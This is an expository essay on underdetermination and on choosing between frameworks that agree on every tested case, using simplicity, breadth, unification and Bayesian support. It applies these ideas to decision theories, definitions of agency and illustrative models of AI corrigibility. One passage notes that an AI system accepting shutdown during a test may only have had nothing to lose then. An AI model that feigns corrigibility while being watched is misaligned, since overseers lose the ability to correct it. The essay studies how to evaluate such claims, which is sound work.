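# How to choose between formal frameworks that agree on every tested case

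## Why agreement on every tested case does not settle the choice

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence does not settle which of several theories to accept. Philosophers of science have studied it mostly in physics, but it can arise wherever two theories agree on every case anyone has checked and differ on some unchecked case. Curve fitting gives a simple example. If three measurements give the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the straight line y = x passes through all of them. So does the curve y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three measured values of x. With c = 1, the curve stays near the line between the measured points. At x = 1.5, the line is at 1.5 and the curve is at 1.125. Beyond the measured points the two move far apart, and at x = 10 the line is at 10 and the curve is at 730.

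A fourth measurement at (3, 3) rules out every curve in this family except the line. But y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through all four points for any c, and a fifth measurement would leave another such family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that each new point eliminates infinitely many curves and leaves infinitely many that still fit. It also warns that little follows directly from this, since scientists rarely arrive at a fundamental theory by drawing curves through points. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan (1990) accepts the general result that, for any finite body of evidence, indefinitely many mutually contrary theories logically entail that evidence. But he denies that this makes them equally reasonable to believe.

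The same problem arises for theories that return a judgement instead of a number. A framework is a formal theory that takes a description of a case and returns a verdict, such as which act is rational or whether a system is an agent. A case can be a thought experiment, a mathematical model or an experiment on a real system. The domain of a framework is the set of cases on which it gives a definite verdict, right or wrong. A separating case is one on which two frameworks give different verdicts. In the curve example, every value of x is a case, the height of the curve is the verdict, and x = 10 is a separating case that nobody has measured.

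AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, has several families of frameworks that agree on familiar cases. One family is decision theories, which are rules for choosing between acts. Causal decision theory picks the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value; evidential decision theory picks the act with the highest expected value when the act itself is treated as evidence about the outcome; functional decision theory has the agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts it. These theories recommend the same act in most everyday choices, but not in cases like Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the choice and arranged the payoffs accordingly.

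An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by its overseers and does not undermine either. A model of corrigibility describes an AI system and its overseer mathematically, so that one can work out whether the system lets the overseer switch it off. A definition of agency states what counts as an agent, which is roughly something that pursues goals. Any serious definition includes people and excludes rocks, so the disputed cases are thermostats, bacteria, companies and AI systems.

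### Ties that end and ties that last

Some ties, which philosophers call transient, last only until more evidence arrives. In 1846 astronomers discovered Neptune after Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams had each inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, and in 1859 Leverrier again proposed an unseen planet, a small one closer to the sun called Vulcan. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without it. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, treats Newton's theory with Vulcan and Einstein's theory without it as tied until 1919, when Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun's gravity displaced the apparent positions of stars during a total eclipse. The two theories predicted displacements of different sizes,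 so the eclipse was a separating case, and Eddington's figure matched Einstein's prediction.

The Vulcan episode also shows how two theories can stay tied even after evidence that should have decided between them. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the twentieth century that a hypothesis yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as how many planets there are, how the telescope works, and what the initial conditions were. When a prediction fails, logic alone does not show whether the hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption is wrong, so a defender can always keep the hypothesis and revise an assumption. If this happens after every failure, Tulodziecki notes, a temporary tie becomes an effectively permanent succession of temporary ones. Duhem thought there was a limit to how long this was reasonable. His example was Jean Biot, who defended the particle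 theory of light through many modifications but eventually gave it up.

Other ties look permanent from the start. Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) gives the standard example. Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at absolute rest. Suppose instead that all of it drifts with some constant velocity v, so that a body that would have been at position x at time t is now at x + vt. The distances between bodies stay the same, and so do their accelerations, because v is constant. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation involve only forces, masses, distances and accelerations, so the drift changes no prediction about what an observer inside the universe could see. Each value of v gives a different theory, but all of these theories are empirically equivalent, meaning that they have the same consequences for observation.

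Van Fraassen's own position is constructive empiricism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, it holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate. An empirically adequate theory is right about everything observable, whether or not it is right about the rest. On this view nobody needs to choose between Newtonian universes. The view does not help with a transient tie, though, because "everything observable" includes what nobody has observed yet. Two theories that diverge on a future observation cannot both be empirically adequate, and believing that either one is adequate already goes beyond the tested cases.

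In 1991 Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that equivalence of this kind is never secure. What counts as observable changes as instruments improve. Theories need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions, and those assumptions change too. So a judgement that two theories are empirically equivalent is relative to the science of its time, and later science may overturn it. Even van Fraassen's example illustrates the point. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a stationary ether, and with that auxiliary assumption they expected optical experiments to reveal motion relative to it.

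The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two answers to the objection that equivalence between theories comes and goes. The first applies equivalence to larger bundles of claims, up to whole systems of the world, including their auxiliary assumptions. The second accepts the objection but holds that a theory is in difficulty if it always has some equivalent, even if not always the same one. The second answer seems better, but it depends on a steady supply of rivals, and most philosophers of science think that the convincing examples are few and come from one highly mathematical area of physics. They also won't suspend belief in a theory just because an equivalent might exist. In 1993, Philip Kitcher demanded that somebody produce the rival explanation first, after which scientists could consider whether it was serious.

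The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2001) argues in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* that alternatives nobody has yet thought of undermine a theory as much as empirical equivalents do, provided that the existing evidence supports them as well as it supports the theory and that this situation keeps recurring. He draws his evidence from the history of science. When Aristotelian mechanics was dominant, the evidence of the day also supported the Cartesian mechanics that would replace it. The same was later true of Cartesian and Newtonian mechanics, and of Newtonian mechanics and its successors. At each stage, scientists had not yet conceived of the later theory. The pattern may not continue, since many of the theories that were once equally supported no longer are.

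The idea that Stanford's induction carries over from natural science to frameworks is a guess, but it has some support. Philosophers argued over causal and evidential decision theory for decades before anyone formulated functional decision theory. Ties between frameworks are also harder to break than ties between physical theories, because philosophers rarely agree on the verdict in a case that separates two frameworks. Finding such a case is easy. Physicists had to wait for an eclipse, whereas a case that separates two decision theories takes only a paragraph to describe, and the literature is full of them.

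### Telling real rivals from apparent ones

It is worth checking that there is a choice to make before looking for evidence. Baumann (2025), in *Underdetermination in Science*, counts a tie as interesting only if the theories are in radical conflict, meaning they cannot both be true. Two kinds of pair fail this test.

Some pairs of frameworks are one theory in two notations. A forecast in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit differ in nearly every number, but the rule F = 1.8C + 32 converts between them. Often the translation is less obvious. Newtonian gravity is usually described as a force, but another version replaces the force with curved spacetime and predicts exactly the same orbits. John Earman offered the two as serious rivals. John Norton replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, that they are notational variants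 of a single theory. Van Fraassen's drifting universes are a similar case. Each adds to Newton's mechanics a claim about absolute velocity that, according to the mechanics itself, no evidence could support, and without that claim they are all the same theory.

Other pairs of frameworks answer different questions. On several respectable views of the mind, a psychological and a physiological explanation of why someone left the room can both be true, even if neither can be reduced to the other. Definitions of agency are mistaken for competing answers to the same question more easily than most. For example, one definition might pick out the systems whose behaviour is easiest to predict from their goals, and another might pick out those that deserve blame for what they do. A chess program could meet the first definition but not the second without any contradiction.

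Douglas Portmore's Deontic Equivalence Thesis, which Baumann discusses in *Going Algorithmic*, holds that any remotely plausible moral theory that does not rank acts by their consequences has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts about what is permitted or required. The counterpart includes whatever the original theory treats as morally relevant in its ranking of outcomes. For example, if the original forbids telling a lie even to prevent two other people from lying, the counterpart ranks the outcome in which the agent lies below the outcome in which the others do. If the thesis is right, no case will produce different verdicts from the two theories. Baumann maintains that they still disagree about why the verdicts are correct. Someone who wants only verdicts can therefore use either theory, but someone who wants the explanation has to choose between them on grounds other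 than their verdicts.

A practical test for most pairs is to state the assumption under which the two agree, drop it, and look for a case that separates them. For example, the particle and wave theories of light both accounted for all of geometric optics, the study of the paths that rays take. They agreed as long as only the paths mattered. Carrier's *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* describes what happened when physicists also considered the causes of refraction, the bending of light as it passes from air into water. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. In the mid-nineteenth century, Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds and found that light is slower in water.

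Two notations for one theory would not have disagreed in the new range, because the translation between them would have carried over. Two theories that answer different questions may disagree, but the disagreement goes away once each verdict includes its question. For example, it can be true both that the chess program is easy to predict from its goals and that it does not deserve blame. If a disagreement remains after translating between the frameworks and including each verdict's question, the frameworks are real rivals. A single separating case proves that two frameworks differ, but a failed search for one may only have missed the right place to look, so ruling out a difference requires a proof that they always agree.

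A rival framework does not necessarily deserve attention just because some possible case would separate it from the original. André Kukla and others have proposed recipes for constructing a competitor to any theory, such as the claim that the world obeys theory T while somebody is watching and other laws the rest of the time. The same recipe works on frameworks. Suppose we add to causal decision theory a rule that, in any case nobody has yet discussed, the agent should choose the act with the lowest expected value. The modified theory agrees with causal decision theory on every tested case. Laudan and Leplin dismissed such constructions as parasitic because all their successes come from the original. Carrier draws a more useful lesson from them. Everyone readily rejects the modified theory even though it fits the evidence so far equally well, so they must be applying a standard other than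 fit with the cases. In the example of the unwatched world, that standard is parsimony, a preference for one uniform account over two.

### What counts as evidence for a framework

Foucault could measure the speed of light in water, but no instrument measures whether an act is rational or what the word "agent" ought to mean. People who defend frameworks therefore appeal to theorems, judgements about thought experiments, and the observed behaviour of real systems.

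Judgements about particular cases play much the same role in ethics as observations do in science. According to Baumann's *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics*, a moral theory should both yield verdicts that match our considered judgements about particular cases and explain those verdicts. But people also have firm convictions about general principles, which may conflict with their judgements about cases. And just as a scientist's theory can influence what the scientist observes, a philosopher's theory can influence the judgement that was supposed to test it. Someone who has taught causal decision theory for twenty years is not a neutral judge of Newcomb's problem. Readers of thought experiments also fill in what the description leaves out. If the story stipulates an infallible predictor and the reader doubts it, the resulting judgement is about a different case. Duhem's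 point applies here too, because a defender whose framework gives an implausible verdict can blame the description of the case instead of the framework.

A theorem is much firmer within its scope. Once someone has checked a proof that any agent meeting certain conditions will accept shutdown, that result is beyond dispute. But the proof doesn't establish whether a given AI system meets the conditions, and a reader who finds the conclusion absurd can reject a premise. Theorems also mislead when people treat stronger, related claims as equally certain. Laudan accuses his opponents of this. Logic guarantees that many rival theories entail any finite body of evidence, but not that the evidence supports them all equally well. Laudan complains that defenders of the stronger claim retreat to the weaker one whenever someone attacks them.

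Observed behaviour matters most for definitions of agency and for claims that a real system is corrigible, but in these cases one behaviour usually fits several explanations. When primatologists place a hungry chimpanzee between a trainer who faces it and one who is turned away, it consistently begs from the one facing it. This suggests that the chimpanzee understands that the trainer must see the gesture to respond. Lisa Bortolotti objects, as Baumann reports, that it may simply have learned that trainers who face it are more likely to feed it. Similarly, an AI system that lets its overseers switch it off during a test may accept correction in general, or it may merely have had nothing to lose on that occasion. Behaviour is even weaker evidence for decision theories, because people's choices show what they are inclined to do, while the theories are about what they ought to do.

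Even when two theories have exactly the same consequences, the evidence may support one of them more. Laudan and Leplin argued that a theory can entail an observation without gaining much support from it. If a cold clears up after several days of drinking coffee, that is what the hypothesis "coffee cures colds" predicts, but it hardly supports the hypothesis. They also argued that evidence can support a theory that does not entail it. Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, does not follow from atomic theory, but on their account it supported atomic theory by supporting the larger programme of statistical mechanics. Samir Okasha has objected that their account combines principles of confirmation that are jointly inconsistent, so the details are in dispute. If the basic idea is right, a framework's connections with other well-supported theories count in its favour even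 when a rival gives the same verdict on every case.

Scientists choose between theories that fit the data equally well by appealing to scope, unifying power and simplicity. Van Fraassen regards these qualities as reasons to use a theory but not to believe it. Scientific realists, who hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, regard them as signs of truth. Tulodziecki thinks both sides expect too much of these qualities. In live scientific controversies, the competing theories usually all have them to some degree, which is why they are serious competitors.

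## Breadth and unification: covering more cases, and covering them with one principle

Breadth seems the easiest of these qualities to define. One framework is broader than another if it covers every case the other covers and some further cases, and its verdicts on the further cases are right. Without that last condition breadth would be worthless, since tossing a coin gives a verdict on every case with two possible answers.

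Often neither framework's domain contains the other's. For example, of two imaginary models of corrigibility, the series model covers a single overseer who gives one order or many, and the committee model covers a single order from one overseer or from several who disagree. The models agree when one overseer gives one order, and neither covers an AI system that builds another AI system. Which model covers more depends on how much weight we give each kind of case. The table uses two sets of illustrative weights, one based on how often each kind of case comes up and the other on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

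| Kind of case | Series model | Committee model | Weight by frequency | Weight by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer, one order | covers | covers | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One overseer, many orders | covers | no verdict | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Several overseers, one order | no verdict | covers | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| An AI system that builds another | no verdict | no verdict | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| **Total for the series model** | | | **0.80** | **0.30** |
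| **Total for the committee model** | | | **0.65** | **0.50** |

The series model scores higher if cases are weighted by frequency, and the committee model scores higher if they are weighted by harm. Cases that both models cover add the same amount to each total, and cases that neither covers add nothing. So two people can disagree about most of the weights and still pick the same model, if they agree on whether repeated orders matter more than disagreeing overseers.

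Counting every kind of case equally does not avoid the problem, because the count depends on how someone divides the cases. In the table, each model covers two of the four kinds. Splitting "several overseers" into "two overseers" and "three or more" would mean that the committee model covers three of five kinds, while the series model still covers two.

The table also assumes that all the verdicts are right, but nobody knows this for untested cases. Suppose the series model has a 90% chance of being right about repeated orders. With the harm weights, its expected score is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the committee model scores higher only if its chance of being right about disagreeing overseers is above 45%. In safety work, a wrong verdict can be worse than none, since people may act on it. If a wrong verdict subtracts as much as a right one adds, the committee model's chance of being right must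 be above 70%.

### Why a broader framework is less likely to be right

Each extra verdict a framework gives is another chance for it to be wrong. If a framework gives verdicts on five kinds of case, and each verdict independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 59%. With ten kinds of case, it is about 35%. If one framework gives all of another's verdicts and adds more, it cannot be more likely to get every verdict right.

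In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper concluded that science does not aim at high probability. The more possibilities a theory rules out, the more content it has, and the less probable it is before anyone tests it. Popper wanted theories with a lot of content because experiments can expose their errors more easily, and he preferred them even when practical obstacles prevented a test. That last preference is hard to apply to safety work. Bold theories are worth proposing because tests will catch their mistakes, but someone who relies on an untested verdict about whether an AI system will accept shutdown doesn't have that protection.

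Choosing the most probable framework does not work either, because anyone can make a framework more probable by withdrawing some of its verdicts. Carried far enough, this leaves only verdicts on cases that people have already tested, and nobody needs a framework for those. It is better to treat breadth and probability as answers to separate questions. Wayne Myrvold's *On The Evidential Import of Unification* (2016) distinguishes how credible a hypothesis is from how worthwhile it is to develop. It cites Wesley Salmon's remark that a scientist might pursue Halley's hypothesis for the information it would provide if true, even if it was no likelier than its rivals. W. V. O. Quine had a similar attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he listed scope among the virtues that people try to maximise when they revise their beliefs, virtues he regarded as pragmatic.

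### Few patterns, many conclusions

A framework can be broad without unifying anything. For example, it could use causal decision theory for medical choices, evidential decision theory for voting, and a separate ruling for each puzzle in the literature. It might cover every case anyone has described, but its rulings would be unrelated and wouldn't help with a new puzzle. Unification means deriving verdicts on apparently unrelated cases from one principle, as defenders of functional decision theory claim to do for decision theory and game theory.

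Michael Friedman suggested in 1974 that science improves understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people must accept as given. In 1989, Kitcher modified this idea by counting patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with some of its terms replaced by blanks. For example, "Organisms with two copies of the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia" becomes "Organisms with two copies of A develop P". The pattern includes rules for filling the blanks, such as that A must be a gene variant and P must be a trait. It also specifies which lines are premises and how the other lines follow from them.

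On Kitcher's account, a set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has more stringent patterns, meaning ones that are harder to satisfy. The stringency requirement excludes patterns so loose that any argument would fit them. Kitcher also forbids using a pattern selectively. An astronomer who uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars cannot refuse to apply it to Venus when the same derivation works there. Similarly, a philosopher who defends a principle because of what it implies in one thought experiment has to accept what it implies in the next, even if that is unwelcome.

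In Kitcher's history of genetics, breadth and unification increase together. The pattern that geneticists took from Mendel around 1900 covers traits that depend on one gene with two variants, one of them completely dominant. A refined pattern allows several genes with any number of variants and doesn't require dominance, but it assumes that offspring inherit genes at different locations independently. In the 1910s, Thomas Hunt Morgan's version replaced this assumption with a probability that two genes on the same chromosome are inherited together. Geneticists extended their theory to cases that didn't fit by revising parts of one pattern rather than writing a separate pattern for each case.

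Kitcher does not specify how to trade off the number of conclusions, the number of patterns and the stringency of those patterns. He concedes that for some possible bodies of belief there may be no correct way to weigh these three factors, though he thinks the comparisons in actual science are clear enough. The weighting problem therefore recurs, and it is probably worse for frameworks because people have done much less to write out their patterns.

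A list is also easy to disguise as a pattern. In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) takes any good pattern and constructs a spurious one of the form "X, therefore X", with filling instructions that restrict X to the sentences that the good pattern can prove. The spurious pattern is a single pattern, yields the same conclusions, and is at least as stringent. By Kitcher's criteria it unifies just as much, although it only derives each fact from itself.

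Kitcher had noticed this danger in earlier work and proposed rejecting any pattern that could prove every sentence if its filling instructions were relaxed. Gijsbers gets around this restriction with "X is bigger than the moon, therefore X is bigger than the moon", which cannot prove every sentence no matter how lax the instructions are. Much the same trick can make the list of rulings about decisions look like a single principle: "Find the case on the list and return the verdict next to it."

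Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert have a different account, which Gijsbers considers more promising as a theory of unification. They count the facts that remain underived. Deriving an observed fact from the rest of what is known increases unification. Adding a new basic hypothesis reduces unification by more than deriving one fact increases it, so inventing a theory to explain a single fact makes knowledge less unified. The list of rulings scores badly on this measure because every verdict on it is a starting assumption.

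### Unification as evidence

None of this explains why anyone should believe the more unified theory. Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, argues that one kind of unification is part of the evidence. A theory unifies two facts in this sense if, once we assume the theory, learning one fact tells us more about the other than it otherwise would. For two facts e₁ and e₂ and a framework F, he measures the information that one gives about the other as

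I(e₁, e₂ given F) = log₂ [ P(e₁ and e₂ given F) ÷ ( P(e₁ given F) × P(e₂ given F) ) ].

This quantity is zero if the facts are independent given F, and positive if either fact makes the other more likely given F. The degree of unification, U, is this quantity minus the same quantity calculated without assuming F.

Suppose the facts are two verdicts, each with probability 1/2 whether or not we assume the framework. Without the framework they are independent, so the probability that both hold is 1/4, and the information is log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/4) = 0. With the framework, either both hold or neither does, so the probability that both hold is 1/2, and the information is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1. The framework therefore unifies the verdicts by one bit.

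That bit is also a bit of support for the framework. If we measure support as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which evidence raises a framework's probability, it follows from Bayes' theorem that

support from e₁ and e₂ together = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + U.

In the example, neither verdict supports the framework on its own, because each has probability 1/2 whether or not the framework is correct. Together they provide one bit of support, which doubles the framework's probability, for instance from 0.1 to 0.2. Myrvold does not need to assume that nature is simple or to give unified theories a higher prior probability.

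A less abstract example is a definition of agency that leaves open only whether an agent must be able to learn. Neither a thermostat nor a chess program with fixed rules can learn, so if both meet the definition's other conditions, either both are agents or neither is. A rival definition has separate rules for appliances and for game-playing programs, so it leaves four combinations open. If each definition's open possibilities start out equally likely, the probability that neither system is an agent is 1/2 on the unified definition and 1/4 on the rival. If people then examine the two systems and conclude that neither is an agent, the odds shift by a factor of two towards the unified definition. The rival does worse because it spreads its probability over more combinations, which is also how Bayesian methods penalise flexibility.

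The measure works only while the definition leaves a question open. If the unified definition states that agents must be able to learn, it entails both verdicts. Each verdict then has probability 1, so neither gives any information about the other. Myrvold shows that the unified definition still has an advantage in the prior probabilities. Its completed version has half the prior probability of its open version, whereas the rival's completed version has only a quarter of the prior probability of its own open version.

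Myrvold's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy and that of Copernicus. Mars takes 1.88 years to travel around the sky relative to the stars, and about every 2.14 years it appears to stop and go backwards for a while. In the outline of Ptolemy's system, with the earth at the centre, a separate circle produces the backward motion. That circle could turn at any speed, so the two numbers are independent. In Copernicus's system, Mars seems to go backwards when the earth overtakes it. The interval between reversals therefore follows from the two planets' periods, since 1 ÷ (1 − 1/1.88) is about 2.14.

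Thomas Kuhn thought the choice between the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems was initially a matter of taste. He counted more than thirty circles in the full form of each, and neither was more accurate. Myrvold thinks Kuhn gave up too early on finding another reason to choose, because even if the systems are equally complicated, only the Copernican outline makes one observation of Mars informative about the other.

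### Conjunctions and coincidences

One objection is that anyone can unify two facts by asserting both. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim raised a version of this problem in 1948, when they noticed that any law follows from the conjunction of itself with another law. Myrvold's measure, U, handles the simple case of two conjoined facts well. Given "e₁ and e₂", each fact has probability 1, so neither gives information about the other. If the facts were independent to begin with, U is zero.

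A cleverer patch asserts a connection between the facts and leaves the details open. Ptolemy's full system did this by tying the motion of the planets' circles to the sun's, and the timing of the planets' backward motion then followed, as it does in Copernicus's system. Myrvold accepts that the observations support the patched system as much as the Copernican one. But the patched system cannot have started out more probable than the outline it was built on, and it should have started out much less probable, because the outline gives no reason to expect the planets' motions to be tied to the sun's.

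In 2004, Marc Lange objected that Myrvold's measure does not distinguish an explanation from a coincidence. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light comes in discrete quanta. An alternative hypothesis is that it does not, but by coincidence behaves as if it did. Both hypotheses make the same phenomena informative about one another. Lange argued that the phenomena still support Einstein's hypothesis more, because it explains them.

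Myrvold replied with an example in which someone presents two identical sequences of ten coin tosses. The sequences might report the tosses of one coin (the one-coin hypothesis), of two separate coins (the two-coin hypothesis), or of two separate coins whose results happened to match (the coincidence hypothesis). Relative to the two-coin hypothesis, the match makes both the one-coin and coincidence hypotheses 1,024 times more probable. But the coincidence hypothesis started out 1/1,024 as probable as the two-coin hypothesis, so those two end up equally probable. They should, because they are equivalent once we know that the sequences match.

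Myrvold agrees that the coincidence is less credible than the explanation, but he attributes this to the coincidence's low prior probability. The evidence raises the probability of both by the same factor. I find no gap in the reply itself, but it depends heavily on the priors.

That weight matters in another of Lange's examples, which *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard, 2018) develops. A patient has a rash on the face and pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs. Lupus causes both symptoms. The patient might instead have both the flu, which can cause pleuritis, and Bloom's syndrome, an unrelated disease that can cause the rash. Lupus is the more unified explanation in the ordinary sense. But Myrvold's measure does not favour it, because once a doctor assumes either explanation, neither symptom gives any further information about the other.

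Myrvold answers that the choice depends on how common the diseases are. Suppose that each of the three affects one person in a thousand, and that the flu and Bloom's syndrome occur independently. Then only one person in a million has both, and if the symptoms are equally likely either way, lupus is a thousand times more probable. If lupus were rarer than the combination, the doctor should favour the combination. Blanchard sees a more general principle, that a hypothesis deserves a higher prior if its explanations of the separate facts support one another. Myrvold doubts that any general preference for common origins is justified, and recommends only that we give low priors to things that seem improbable.

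If a unified framework and a patched one connect the same verdicts in the same way, no test of those verdicts will favour either. The dispute is then entirely about priors, and the defender of the patched framework can start from different ones. Doctors can base their priors on how common a disease is, but nobody has statistics on how often principles of rational choice turn out to be correct.

In *Unification and Surprise*, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid argue that finding a unified theory that fits the data can be further evidence for that theory. In their toy calculation, scientists begin with a probability of 2/11 that the correct theory is a unified one. If some unified theory was bound to fit the data anyway, the probability that the one they find is correct stays at about 0.18. But if a unified theory would fit the data only one time in ten when the correct theory is not unified,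 the probability rises to 0.66. This also explains why conspiracy theories gain no support from tying so many facts together, because it is no surprise that someone managed to construct one.

By that standard, a unified framework often deserves less credit than a unified theory in physics. Decision theorists usually know the famous puzzles before they propose a principle, and they can adjust it until the verdicts come out right. A principle designed for one group of puzzles would be more impressive if it also gave acceptable verdicts on a group its author had not considered. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell likewise thought that the best evidence for a scientific hypothesis came when scientists fitted it to one class of facts and unexpectedly found that it also accounted for another.

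### Support from a more general theory

Laudan and Leplin's argument about Brownian motion relies on the idea that a theory can gain support from a more general theory that entails it. Their example of continental drift shows the steps more clearly. Continental drift is the theory that every region of the earth's surface was once at a very different latitude and longitude. It entails that climates have changed all over the earth, and that the magnetism of old rocks points in a different direction from that of recent rocks in the same region. Measurements of old rocks support continental drift, and through it the claim about climate.

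John Earman replied that nobody can judge how serious underdetermination is without specifying a method of inductive inference, which Laudan and Leplin had not done. If we use probabilities, we can at least see when their argument works. A framework is never less probable than a theory that entails it. Suppose a framework has probability 0.3 and a general theory that entails it has probability 0.1. If new evidence raises the theory's probability to 0.6, the framework's probability must rise to at least 0.6. But if the evidence raises the theory's probability only to 0.2, the framework's probability could stay the same or even fall.

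Suppose two models of corrigibility give the same verdict on every case, but one follows from a general theory of how uncertain agents value information. The theory's success in other fields would then be a reason to prefer that model, provided the theory entails it without further assumptions. If the derivation also assumes that the AI system is uncertain about what its overseer wants, the theory's success elsewhere is no evidence that a particular AI system has that uncertainty.

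## Simplicity: counting what can be adjusted to fit

People often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians and philosophers usually measure simplicity by counting degrees of freedom, the parts of a framework that can be adjusted to fit the cases. The best-understood reason to keep the count low is that extra degrees of freedom lead to overfitting, where a model matches the known data, errors included, so closely that it predicts new data badly.

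### How fitting the errors spoils the predictions

Suppose that the true relation between two quantities is y = x, and that someone measures y at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Four of the measurements are exact, but the one at x = 2 comes out as 2.1. A polynomial with n coefficients can pass through any n points that have different values of x, so one with five coefficients passes through all five:

y = x + 0.1 · x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4) ÷ 4.

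The added term is 0.1 at x = 2 and zero at the other four points, so the curve reproduces the error exactly. Its predictions get worse beyond the data, where it gives 6 instead of 5 at x = 5 and 104.5 instead of 10 at x = 10.

A straight line has only two coefficients and cannot pass through all five points. The line with the smallest sum of squared misses is y = x + 0.02. It misses the bad measurement by 0.08 and the other four by 0.02 each, so the bad measurement stands out. At x = 10, the line is wrong by only 0.02.

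A sixth measurement, y = 5 at x = 5, refutes the curve. But a polynomial with six coefficients passes through all six points, and at x = 10 it gives −147.5, whereas the previous curve gave 104.5. The best-fitting line through the six points still gives about 10. In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), the philosopher Timothy Williamson points out that someone who adds a coefficient for every new measurement may never converge on the right equation. They also stop noticing mistakes, because a curve that passes through every point leaves no outliers.

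### Akaike's criterion

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a correction for overfitting. John Norton's *Simplicity in Model Selection* (2021) illustrates it with 100 tosses of a coin. One model has no parameters and sets the chance of heads at 1/2. Another has one parameter, the chance of heads, and fits it to the data. If 55 tosses come up heads, the fitted chance is 0.55.

The likelihood of a hypothesis, L, is the probability it gives to the observed data. The natural logarithm of the likelihood is −69.3 for the fixed model and −68.8 for the fitted one. The fitted model was bound to do at least as well, since it could have chosen 1/2 too. Akaike's criterion therefore subtracts the number of parameters, d, and selects the model with the highest value of

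log L − d.

After the subtraction, the fitted model scores −69.8 and the fixed model stays at −69.3, so the criterion selects the fixed model. With 40 heads, the fitted model scores −68.3, so the criterion selects it instead. The extra parameter improves the score only if there are fewer than 43 heads or more than 57.

The size of the penalty comes from comparing scores on the data used for fitting with scores on new data. The fitted chance scores on average half a unit better than the true chance on the tosses used to fit it, because it also fits the random variation in that sample, and half a unit worse on fresh tosses of the same coin. Its score on the old tosses therefore overstates its likely score on new ones by one unit, and each further parameter adds another unit.

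Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought this result to philosophers' attention in 1994. They argued that it helps to explain why scientists are right to prefer simple theories, and they applied it to the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy. Norton thinks this application goes too far, because Akaike solved the problem of finding a relation hidden by random noise, and noise is not essential to the choice between the two astronomical systems.

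The derivation also assumes that new data resemble the old. It averages over all the data sets that the same process might produce. It assumes that the model contains the true hypothesis and that there are plenty of data. Myrvold and William Harper have described cases in which the criterion selects hypotheses that extrapolate badly. Norton replies that this is to be expected when the true hypothesis lies outside the models being compared.

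The assumption about new data is the hardest to satisfy when comparing frameworks. The cases that separate frameworks are usually unlike the tested ones, which is why the frameworks disagree about them. A framework that would do well on more cases like the tested ones may still fail when someone predicts the agent's choice or when an AI system can rewrite itself.

### A penalty for frameworks that fit exactly

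Akaike's correction was designed for noisy data, but rival frameworks often match every accepted verdict exactly. Norton gives a simple analogy for data without errors, in which a family of curves is scored by the number of points that one of its members hits, minus the number of parameters. For three points on a straight line, the lines score 3 − 2 = 1 and the cubics score 3 − 4 = −1. A negative score means that many curves in the family would hit the same points, so the data do not single one out. The score favours the line without assuming that nature is simple, but if the true curve is a cubic, the line is still wrong, even though it is the only line that fits.

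Bayesian reasoning penalizes adjustable settings, and the penalty applies directly to yes/no verdicts. Suppose that a definition of agency has five yes/no settings, such as whether an agent must be able to learn and whether it must have a body. Its defenders choose the settings to fit the accepted verdicts, and only one of the 32 possible combinations yields them. If all 32 were equally likely beforehand, the definition gave the accepted verdicts a probability of 1/32. A rival that has no settings and entails the same verdicts gave them a probability of 1. By Bayes' theorem, the verdicts shift the odds towards the rival by a factor of 32.

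If the adjustable definition started out 32 times as probable as its rival, the two end up equally probable. If two combinations of settings would have matched the verdicts, the penalty is only a factor of 16. A setting that the defenders had good independent reason to fix in advance adds no penalty. So the penalty depends on how many other sets of verdicts the definition could have been adjusted to fit, and a long definition with no settings incurs none.

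The defenders may object that once they have chosen all five settings, their definition leaves nothing open and entails every verdict, just as the rival does. Norton describes a similar trick that defeats Akaike's criterion. Someone fits a model with two parameters, then defines a new model in which the second parameter is fixed at its best-fitting value. The new model fits equally well with one fewer parameter, so it scores better on the criterion.

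A Bayesian can answer, as Myrvold did about completed definitions, that the penalty now takes the form of a lower prior, because this version was only one of 32 equally likely versions. The defenders can reply that it was always the most plausible version, but that is suspicious if they never mentioned it before seeing the verdicts.

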